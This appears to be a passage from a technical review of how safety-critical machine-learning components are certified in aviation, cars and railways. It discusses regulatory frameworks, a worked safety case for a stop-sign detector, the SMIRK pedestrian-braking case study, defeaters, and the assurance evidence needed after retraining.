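EASA has started to turn this guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy aviation AI that assists people (Level 1 in EASA's scheme) or works cooperatively with them (Level 2). The notice covers data-driven systems, including unsupervised learning, according to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, Avionics and Testing Innovations' repost of EASA's announcement. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA still had to respond to them. A second proposal will then apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. Until EASA finishes this work, applicants have only the concept paper and their own special conditions for guidance.

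EASA published the proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent.

In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller defines symbolic AI, which EASA calls logic- and knowledge-based, as solving problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base. Hybrid AI combines this with machine learning. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the third issue's opening chapters, explains that a knowledge-based system differs from a program with individually hand-written rules because its reasoning engine draws conclusions that nobody wrote down. The third issue therefore sets a separate assurance process for these systems, which examines whether the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative.

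Under these definitions, a detector whose labels pass through a logical solver would probably count as hybrid AI, and the team would need evidence about the rules as well as the images. A shield that only looks up permitted actions in a fixed table would probably count as ordinary software. A formal proof about a network isn't symbolic AI, because it is evidence about a component rather than part of one.

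According to the same post, EASA also proposes to lower a component's required assurance level by one step if the component demonstrably makes operations safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. This is reasonable, since a warning system that misses some hazards can still save lives. But if the accidents it prevents are rare, the applicant may need almost as much data to show the benefit as the lower level would spare them from collecting.

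### ED-324 and assurance level C

ED-324, which SAE International calls ARP6983, is the standard the joint aerospace committee is writing for learned components. It has two V-shaped phases. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the first covers design and validation, and the second covers implementation and verification on the target hardware. Existing standards for aircraft software and hardware still apply in the second phase. According to the same paper, regulators are expected to accept the finished standard as a means of compliance, an agreed way of showing that a product meets the rules.

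The August 2025 draft, as SAE International and EUROCAE presented it, covers only supervised models that don't learn in service, and only up to level C. Engineers assign these levels according to the worst effect of a failure:

- A: catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft
- B: hazardous, for example with serious or fatal injuries to a few people
- C: major, for example a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew
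- D: minor
- E: no effect on safety

For large aircraft, a major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Confirming that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. For a catastrophic failure, which is limited to one in a billion hours, it takes three billion. A large test programme can therefore support roughly level C at most, although the committee justifies stopping at that level by the uncertainty of a new technology. The runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied is at level A and so would not qualify, but a detector that only warns pilots about a no-entry sign might, depending on the hazard assessment.

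The draft leaves out information security, on which EUROCAE is preparing a separate report, so it presumably also leaves out evidence that the data has not been deliberately poisoned. The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds", which makes the choice of threshold very important. A detector can reach a mean average precision of 0.90 and count as safe under this definition while still missing too many signs.

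In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 and was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) confirms that status as of 2 October. EUROCAE plans companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning for June 2027.

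### The FAA's application-by-application approach

The FAA prefers to learn from real applications before it writes general rules. Applicants use the existing certification process wherever it works. For anything new, they agree with the FAA on the necessary evidence in an issue paper, which records how one project will show compliance. The agency wants to begin with less critical functions and with models that do not change in service.

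At meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants will need to set requirements:

- precision: how closely outputs match the expected ones
- behaviour: what the model does inside and outside its operational design domain
- expected error: a statistical estimate of the error in use
- confidence: a statistical assessment of how good the model's calculated output is
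- sensitivity: how much outputs change when inputs change
- data completeness: whether the data cover all valid inputs

Applicants must then show that the deployed system meets these requirements. Most of them concern the model, one concerns the data, and none concerns the training procedure. Under the definition of behaviour, every output inside the operational design domain is "intended" and every output outside it is "unintended". A detector that misses a clean stop sign in daylight therefore shows intended behaviour with an error, and so does one with a backdoor triggered by a yellow sticker. The requirements on error and sensitivity would have to catch such failures.

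In its roadmap, the FAA also expects applicants to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements, although Collins Aerospace has called the traceability objectives irrelevant for learned models. Issue papers let the FAA and an applicant settle such conflicts for one product before there is a general answer, but every later applicant may have to negotiate again. Bezzecchi and colleagues also worry that companies will have to certify the same component twice, once in the United States and once in Europe, at a cost that could keep it off the market.

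### Road vehicles

Two ISO standards divide up the hazards of a car's electronics. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a memory fault that changes one of the stop-sign detector's weights. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the design is inadequate or people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Most failures of a learned component fall under ISO 21448, for example when the detector misses a half-hidden sign even though the hardware is working.

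ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It covers how to derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage data, choose a technology and development measures, verify and validate the result, monitor it in use, and establish confidence in the development tools. These topics correspond closely to the stages of AMLAS. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a preliminary kind of document that ISO must replace or withdraw after a limited time. It is voluntary, and a car maker can cite it as evidence of good practice, but complying with it does not amount to legal approval to sell the car.

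### General functional safety and railways

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have derived their own standards from it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which discusses how AI fits into this tradition, sorts AI technology into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods to achieve the desired properties, and those for which nobody knows sufficient methods. The stop-sign detector is at best in the second class. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. The TS 22440 series is meant to supply them, but ELISA still listed it as a draft in June 2026.

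For railway software, European standard EN 50716 applies. CENELEC, which publishes it, circulated a draft amendment on AI in April 2026, with comments due by 26 June and publication planned for April 2027. The draft, *Railway Applications*, contains guidance and no new technical requirements. If a learned component performs a safety function, developers must write the software for the model and its training algorithm to the level of rigour that the function requires. For the trained result, the draft lists four challenges that may not be solvable with present techniques or those under development:

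- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying the trained software
- checking that the model has learned the correct function
- dealing with adversarial attacks and the lack of causal reasoning

The draft's explanation of the second challenge is too pessimistic for small networks. It treats the structure of trained software as impossible to analyse, which would prevent developers from supplementing tests with static analysis (examining a program without running it). But in the 2026 competition, seven verification tools answered all 62 questions about the aircraft-part networks. The explanation is much more accurate for a camera-based detector of railway signals.

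The stated reason for limiting the draft to clarifications is that there are no mature, widely accepted standards to refer to. That is understandable, but it leaves railway developers without a recognised way to get such a detector approved.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets duties for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning. Developers must document their training methods. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements and leaves most of the technical questions to standards.

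These duties apply directly to some products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment. For aircraft, cars and trains, EU bodies must instead take the duties into account when they write the rules for each sector. Article 108 requires this for aviation, and EASA issued NPA 2025-07 in response. Similar articles cover cars and trains.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the AI Act and the basic aviation regulation. The amended law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 10 and 15 will not apply directly to the stop-sign detector on either date, and its maker will have to meet equivalent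 duties only once they appear in the rules for vehicles.

### Objectives and safety cases

ISO 26262 requires a safety case, which can include the assurance argument about the AI system that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for. EN 50129 requires a safety case for railway signalling projects. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that the ED-324 committee consulted, is also built around a safety case. EASA, the ED-324 committee and the FAA instead work mainly with objectives and agreed means of compliance. The AI Act requires risk management and technical documentation, but not a safety case.

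Lists of objectives are easier to audit, and they let a regulator compare applicants. But a team could satisfy every data objective without explaining why a shortage of foggy images is tolerable given the hazard. EASA (2026) seems aware of this risk. In a paper for a September conference, it advised other authorities not to treat its themes as separate checklists, and to ask applicants how their evidence is linked to the safety assessment. Applicants can use a safety case to explain that link, even where no rule requires one.

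| Regime | Scope | Data | Training | Trained and deployed model | Formal methods | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Aviation; AI that assists or works with people | Quality, and coverage of the operating domain | Documented process; qualified tools if claimed as evidence | Generalisation bounds, stability, robustness, checks on target | Under study as a means of compliance | Guidance; rule proposal pending |
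| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation; fixed supervised models up to level C | Quality criteria and verified data sets | Defined design process | Verification before and after implementation | Existing supplement (DO-333) for conventional code | Draft |
| FAA | Individual US applications | Coverage of valid inputs | Agreed for each project | Precision, error, confidence, sensitivity | Agreed for each project | Roadmap and issue papers |
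| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Data requirements and management | Justified technology, measures and tools | Verification, safety analysis, monitoring | Optional | Published, voluntary |
| TR 5469 and TS 22440 | General functional safety | Guidance only | Guidance only | Guidance only | None required | Published report; draft series |
| EN 50716 amendment | Railway software | Completeness listed as unsolved | Usual rules for the training code | Verification and validation listed as unsolved | Trained model treated as impossible to analyse | Draft guidance |
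| EU AI Act | High-risk AI in the EU | Relevant, representative, as complete and error-free as possible | Documentation | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Not named | In force; high-risk duties postponed |

### What has been approved

The best-documented case in aviation is the Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how the network's data, training and test evidence can show compliance. This establishes what evidence the company must produce, but the product still needs approval based on that evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they present it as a demonstration that existing processes can certify learned algorithms.

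Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 conference paper describes the agency's guidance, proposed rules and research, but doesn't name an approved product.

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. The main evidence came from a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), who enrolled 900 patients in primary care clinics. Before the trial, they froze the software and set minimum results of 85 per cent for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) and 82.5 per cent for specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The software achieved 87.2 per cent sensitivity and 90.7 per cent specificity. The agency has since begun to accept pre-agreed plans for later changes to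 such models.

The trial tested the frozen model directly, on new patients in the clinics that would use it. A few hundred patients were enough because the required rates were modest. Missing about one case in eight was acceptable because a later screening may still catch the disease. A car's stop sign detector must miss far fewer than one sign in eight, so it needs a much larger test.

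## Assembling, challenging and maintaining the safety case

A simple safety case for the stop-sign detector can use just one set of test results to support the claim that the model meets its requirements. A reviewer will then ask why anyone should trust the test images, whether the tested weights are the ones in the car, and what the tests could have missed. The answers use the evidence on data, training and proofs.

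### The stop-sign case in numbered claims

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, presents an early version of the argument pattern that AMLAS uses. In this version, only the verification results directly support the claim about the model. The requirements, the operating environment, the model, both data sets and the verification results each have a confidence argument, which lists the properties the item must have, what the team did to achieve each one, and the evidence from that work.

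For the stop sign, suppose the car has no map as a backup, so the detector has to meet the whole car's limit of 1 missed sign in 5,000. The central claims are then:

- Claim 2: the trained model, identified by a hash of its weights, meets its safety requirements on the British roads described in the operational design domain.
- Claim 2.1: it fails to report a sign before the braking point in fewer than 1 in 5,000 encounters. The evidence is 14,978 randomly drawn encounters without a failure.
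- Claim 2.2: it has no gross weakness in any listed condition. The evidence is a separate result for each condition.
- Claim 2.3: fog up to a stated strength does not make it lose any sign in the verification images. The evidence is a proof for each image.

The confidence arguments support a second group:

- Claim C1: a model that meets these requirements does its share in making the car obey stop signs. The evidence is expert review, and simulation with the worst pattern of errors that the requirements permit.
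- Claim C2: the verification data represent expected use, have correct labels and stayed hidden from the developers. The evidence is the choice of routes, a label audit and access records.
- Claim C3: the development data cover the listed conditions and come only from approved sources. The evidence is counts of combinations and provenance records.
- Claim C4: the logged training run produced the tested weights, and the log lists every candidate. The evidence is an exact repeat of the run and the version history.
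- Claim C5: the fog formula resembles real fog, and the proofs are correct. The evidence is a comparison with photographs, and certificates that a separate program has checked.

A full case needs similar claims about false reports and position errors. It also needs a unique label for each claim. Paterson and colleagues' published patterns use the labels G2.2 and G2.3 for two different claims each, one about requirements and one about data.

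The confidence claims do not all matter equally. If C2 is false, the 14,978 successes provide little evidence about British roads, and claim 2.1 is no longer supported. If C3 is false, claim 2.1 can still be supported, because a large random sample will reveal any common weakness, whatever its cause. C3 and C4 matter most for failures that random tests would almost never trigger, such as those caused by a backdoor.

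### SMIRK, a complete published case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it in a two-year Swedish project with industry partners, which they describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They published the code, the data and the safety case, which contains all 34 items that AMLAS calls for.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes the camera image to a YOLO detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network, the anomaly detector, compresses that part of the image and tries to rebuild it. A poor copy suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, and SMIRK then ignores it. Otherwise, hand-written rules check that the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air, and if it is, the car brakes. The operational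 design domain is deliberately limited to a rural road on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian.

The simulator had eight pedestrian figures, and the team ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. The development data contained three of the figures, the internal test data contained two, and the verification data contained the other three: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Cones, cubes and other simple shapes represented harmless objects. Engineers who had taken no part in developing the model then tested it on 208,884 images.

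| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 metres | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone fails the third requirement but meets it when combined with the anomaly detector. Borg and colleagues conclude that the combination meets every requirement, but it fails the fourth as they worded it. That requirement says that 99 per cent of sequences must have no more than one miss. With the combination, 2.3 per cent of sequences have more than one, and Borg and colleagues compare this with a limit of 3 per cent instead of 1.

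More seriously, the published figures show that the component misses the construction worker too often. The anomaly detector adds 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them are of him. He appears in roughly 29,000 images at that distance, so the component misses him in about 9 per cent of them, above the limit of 7 per cent. Another requirement is that the component must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. It probably misses him because nobody in the development data wears work clothes. Borg and colleagues, however, name children as the most troublesome group.

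A per-frame miss rate may also understate the danger. SMIRK never re-evaluates an object it has rejected, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian in one frame can prevent it from braking for that pedestrian at all.

In whole-system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a simple shape. Only four of the 25 included the construction worker. The scenarios are supposed to cover every pair of values, but 25 scenarios can't do this, because six pedestrians and five walking angles make 30 pairs and each scenario covers only one of them. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one of them, its speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second, although it had about a second to brake, which should have slowed it by several metres per second. The behaviour of either the brakes or the simulation therefore needs explaining.

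SMIRK is still a good example, because outsiders can find these faults only thanks to how much the team published, and few companies publish as much. Borg and colleagues report that their industry partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The team also had trouble with negative examples, because nothing appears in a simulated scene unless somebody scripts it. Team members needed training to understand the metrics, since a detection counts as a false positive if it finds a pedestrian but draws the box poorly. The safety case was large even though the domain was minimal.

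### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason a claim may be false or its support may fail. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a missed sign. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as wrong labels. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. The 9 per cent miss rate for the construction worker would be a rebutting defeater for a claim that SMIRK recognises pedestrians whatever they wear.

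A reviewer of the stop-sign data might notice from the provenance records that all the verification drives took place between November and March, when the trees are bare. This undermines claim C2. Suppose that in summer leaves half-cover 1 sign in 50, and that the detector misses 5 per cent of those. It then misses 1 sign in 1,000 because of leaves alone, which is five times the limit. More winter data would not help. The team could record encounters throughout the year, or restrict the claim to winter, which would make the car unusable for half the year.

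The training log might show that the approved model was the fourth one the developers had submitted for verification. The verifiers used fresh data each time, so nothing leaked. But a detector whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and if all four were that poor, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%.

The test results are accurate, but they no longer support the stated confidence, so this defeater undercuts claim 2.1. If the team had planned for four attempts, it could have allowed each a 1.25 per cent chance of passing a detector at the limit. Each attempt would then have needed about 21,900 encounters without a failure instead of 14,978.

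A reviewer examining the model might suspect that the detector relies on road markings as well as the sign. British stop signs usually come with a solid white line and the word STOP on the tarmac, and both disappear when workers resurface a junction. Testers can edit the markings out of verification images and count how many more signs the detector misses. If it misses many more, they should check real junctions that have just been resurfaced, because the editing itself may have caused the misses. Claim 2.1 could still be true, since a random sample includes such junctions as often as drivers meet them. But every car in the fleet might run the same sign until the road is repainted, so claim 2.2 would need a new condition and new tests.

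Reviewers should also look for a shared cause behind evidence that seems separate. Suppose that a road test and a proof about behaviour in fog each have a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, both mislead 1 per cent of the time. If the same faulty labelling instructions account for half of each chance, and the other causes are independent, both mislead about 5.3 per cent of the time. In SMIRK, one simulator supplied the training images, the verification images and the system tests, so an unrealistic feature of it could affect all three. Borg and colleagues identify the radar signatures as a possible example, since all pedestrians have the same signature, as do all the simple shapes.

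Untested assumptions tend to sit in the context of a claim, where nobody has to give evidence for them. The largest one in the AMLAS pattern is that the hazard analysis was right. For each context, a reviewer can ask what would happen if it were false and who would notice.

### Assurance 2.0

The software assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, a method they introduced in a 2020 manifesto. They want each step of an argument to be deductive where possible, so that a claim must be true if its supporting claims are true. Anything else needed to make the step valid becomes a "side-claim" with its own support. In the stop-sign case, the step from 14,978 successes to claim 2.1 needs the side-claim that the encounters are a random sample of expected use. This is the weakest point of the argument, and readers could miss it if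 it were left unstated.

Their standard is indefeasibility, which means that a claim is justified when the assessors have looked hard for defeaters and can think of no credible new information that would change the decision. Any remaining doubts go on a list, with a reason why the risk from each is acceptable. The team keeps its answers to defeaters in the case so that later reviewers do not have to think of the same objections again.

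Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. A detector with a tenth of the permitted failure rate passes the 14,978 encounters about 74 per cent of the time, and one at the limit passes 5 per cent of the time, so the good detector is about 15 times as likely to pass. Suppose that 90 per cent of good detectors and 80 per cent of bad ones come with a tidy training log. A good detector is then only about 1.1 times as likely to have one. The log is therefore almost worthless as direct evidence of safety, although it is worth having for other reasons, such as revealing the three failed submissions.

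### Putting numbers on confidence

It is tempting to carry such numbers up to the top of the argument. If a conclusion follows deductively from several claims, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims, however they are related. With 20 claims that each deserve 99 per cent confidence, the conclusion deserves at least

1 − 20 × 0.01 = 80%.

To guarantee 95 per cent confidence overall, the average doubt per claim would have to be 0.25 per cent, and nobody can reliably tell a claim that warrants 99 per cent confidence from one that warrants 99.75. The result also depends on how the claims are divided. If a team splits one claim into five and cautiously gives each 99 per cent, its total falls even though it has learned nothing new about the car.

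In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed the published methods and found that they can give implausible results, and that their inventors mostly support them with one example that works. Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and found that they were wary of numerical methods and mostly relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists.

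Dong and colleagues, by contrast, argue that learned components need explicitly probabilistic claims because their behaviour is too uncertain for any other kind. This is right about failure rates, but confidence in an argument is a different quantity. More driving can confirm or refute a claim that the detector makes fewer than 1 miss in 5,000, but no experiment on the car can check a claim that the assessors are 90 per cent sure the argument is sound, because that claim is about the assessors.

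The two often appear in one formula. In the calculation by Kläs and colleagues, the 99.99 per cent confidence also has to cover the share of use outside the planned conditions. They acknowledge that experts usually have to estimate this share, and that the estimate should be pessimistic enough to match that confidence. It's hard to see how an expert could know that an estimate is pessimistic enough to be wrong only once in 10,000 times. A team can still use rough numbers to find the weakest part of its case, as long as nobody treats the total as a measurement.

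### Trust in the component or in the architecture

All the evidence in claims 2 and C1 to C5 concerns the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, would rely on that component as little as possible. Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore surround the learned component with simpler guards, some of them conventional and highly assured, and base the safety case on those guards.

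The best argument for their view is that a guard can greatly relax the requirement on the detector. Suppose a reliable map of stop lines covers all but 1 in 500 signs, the exceptions being at new junctions and roadworks. The car then needs the detector only for those exceptions, and it meets the limit of 1 in 5,000 if the detector misses no more than 1 in 10 of them. Showing this takes 29 unmapped signs without a miss, compared with 14,978 encounters for the detector alone. Meeting 29 such signs by chance would take the verifiers about 14,500 encounters, but they can pick signs at random from the roadworks register and drive straight to them. They could not do the same for the signs a neural network will miss, because nobody can look those up in advance.

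Those who work on the component reply that guards seldom remove it from the critical path. Kläs and colleagues say that an architecture can make a learned component less critical but can rarely remove it from that path completely. A guard can use a map to locate the stop line, but it needs its own perception to detect a child on the crossing. If that perception uses a neural network, developers face the same problem of assuring a learned component.

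SMIRK illustrates this reply. The radar can detect an object but cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a cone, so the decision depends on the camera network. The guard against unfamiliar objects is also a learned component, and it caused nearly all the failures to detect the construction worker.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards often need learned perception and that both approaches are then necessary, but they argue that designers can still reduce the trust they place in it, for example by using different kinds of sensor or dividing the domain into small parts with simpler demands. The disagreement is therefore about where to direct effort first. Work on the architecture seems more useful for stop signs, because they don't move and can be mapped. Detecting pedestrians will depend heavily on the learned component whatever surrounds it, so its data and tests deserve more of the effort.

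### Do safety cases work?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years. The people preparing the case had come to treat it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

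Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also found little published evidence, apart from opinion, on whether safety cases are effective.

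In a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) used more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners to set out seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, with the evidence for and against each. Practitioners' testimony can show that engineers find preparing a safety case useful, for instance because it reveals gaps in their reasoning, but not that systems with a safety case have fewer accidents than they would have had without one. That comparison would be very hard to make, because accidents are rare and the industries that use safety cases differ from those that don't in many other ways.

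Defenders of safety cases can plausibly say that the Nimrod case was a bad one and that a hostile reviewer would have caught it. This is the main reason for recording defeaters, the objections that could undermine a case's argument. But a team can list weak objections and answer them all, so people from outside the project who gain nothing from approval should choose at least some of the objections.

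Recent work on vision-language-action (VLA) models for driving shows how easily the bias gets into a method. These models receive camera images and an instruction such as "turn left here", and output driving actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two argument patterns for them. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing. The second pattern is useful because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. To support the second pattern, the paper extends the usual hazard analysis with a list of safe instructions and their expected outcomes.

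They tried the patterns on SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator. In their procedure, they build the claims from the hazard analysis and then search the system's documentation for evidence to support each of the lowest-level claims. The procedure has no step for finding contrary evidence, but one would be easy to add.

The patterns also rely on perception for the hardest part. Reversing is safe on an empty drive but dangerous with a child behind the car, so the model can correctly reject the instruction "Reverse" only if it detects the child. The safety case therefore still needs claims about missed objects, like those for the stop sign, and new claims about language. Testers would have to sample instructions as well as roads, but nobody has an operational profile of what passengers will say.

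### What retraining changes

Developers retrain models often, and each retraining replaces the model that the safety case covers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that traditional cases assume a configuration that stays fixed after approval. A company that builds on another firm's language model may not control when that model changes. The maker of the stop-sign detector controls when its model changes, and can work out in advance what an update would affect, such as retraining with 20,000 additional foggy images.

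| Evidence | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and requirements | Keep | They concern the car and its roads |
| Records and audits of the old images | Keep | The images are the same; the new ones need their own checks |
| Verification data | Keep if still unseen | They lose their value if the developers learned from them |
| Training log and repeat run | Redo | The old log describes other weights |
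| Test results and proofs about the network | Redo | They hold only for the old weights |
| Proofs about the controller or a shield | Keep | They assume only that the detector's reports stay within set limits |
| Tests on the car's computer | Redo | Conversion rounds the new weights differently |
| Anomaly detector | Check again | What counts as familiar has changed |

An update can improve a model's average performance and still make the car worse at particular junctions. If the old model misses 150 of 3,000 difficult signs and the new one misses 120, the new model may have found 100 signs that the old one missed and missed 70 that the old one found. Yan and colleagues (2021) call these new misses negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training*. Testers can find them only by comparing the two models' results sign by sign, as they also need to do for the trained and deployed models.

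The team then needs to examine the 70 signs that the network detected before but now misses. If 40 of them are at dusk, training on the foggy images has probably made the network worse in low light. If the signs have nothing in common, chance in the training may explain the losses. The team can check this by retraining on the old data with a new random seed and counting the signs that the network newly misses. If there are again about 70, the new images probably didn't cause the losses, but the cars will still miss those signs.

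Comparing the models can also rescue some of the old evidence. Whenever the new model fails, the old one either failed too or succeeded, so

P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(new fails where old succeeds).

If each term on the right is below 1 in 10,000, the new model is within the limit of 1 in 5,000. The old tests and service record can support the first term. For the second, the team runs both models on recorded drives and has people check only the places where the models disagree. The team needs no labels where the models agree, because the first term already counts any sign that both miss.

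This reduces the labelling but not the driving. To show each term with 97.5 per cent confidence, and so the total with 95 per cent, the team needs about 36,900 random encounters without a failure of the relevant kind. At one sign every 20 miles, that is about 740,000 miles of recordings, or 25 days for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 30 miles a day. The cars must also pass enough different signs, and the old record counts only if the roads have not changed.

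Many teams keep every failure from the field as a permanent test. This is good practice because it helps them avoid having to fix the same failure twice. But developers train against these cases, so passing them is weak evidence about how the model will perform on other cases.

Sometimes the requirements have to change as well. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Its use revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed, in which the system correctly reports cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue. Retraining to meet the old requirements could not have fixed this, so the team had to go back to the hazard analysis.

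### Agreeing on changes in advance

A regulator that demanded a full new approval for every update would discourage companies from repairing known faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an alternative for medical devices, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without a new submission. The agency's final guidance on plans for AI, first issued in December 2024, asks for three parts:

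- A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify each one.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive and learn about the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

The device must stay within its intended use, and a change that fails its tests should not be released. For an eye-disease detector, a plan might allow retraining on images from two more kinds of camera, if sensitivity and specificity stay above set values on new patients for each camera. Detecting a second disease would be outside the plan.

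The method's main strength is that the manufacturer has to choose the tests and pass marks before it knows how the new model performs. It can't lower a threshold from 99 per cent to 97 after seeing the result, as may have happened by accident with SMIRK. The weakness is that a plan covers only the changes somebody foresaw, so it may not cover the repair that an unexpected fault needs.

A plan for the stop-sign detector would also have to limit the number of attempts. Suppose the maker releases an update every month, and each must pass a test that a detector at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If all twelve updates in a year were at that limit, the chance that at least one would reach the road would be about 46 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, each monthly test would need about 27,400 encounters without a failure, nearly twice as many as the original approval.
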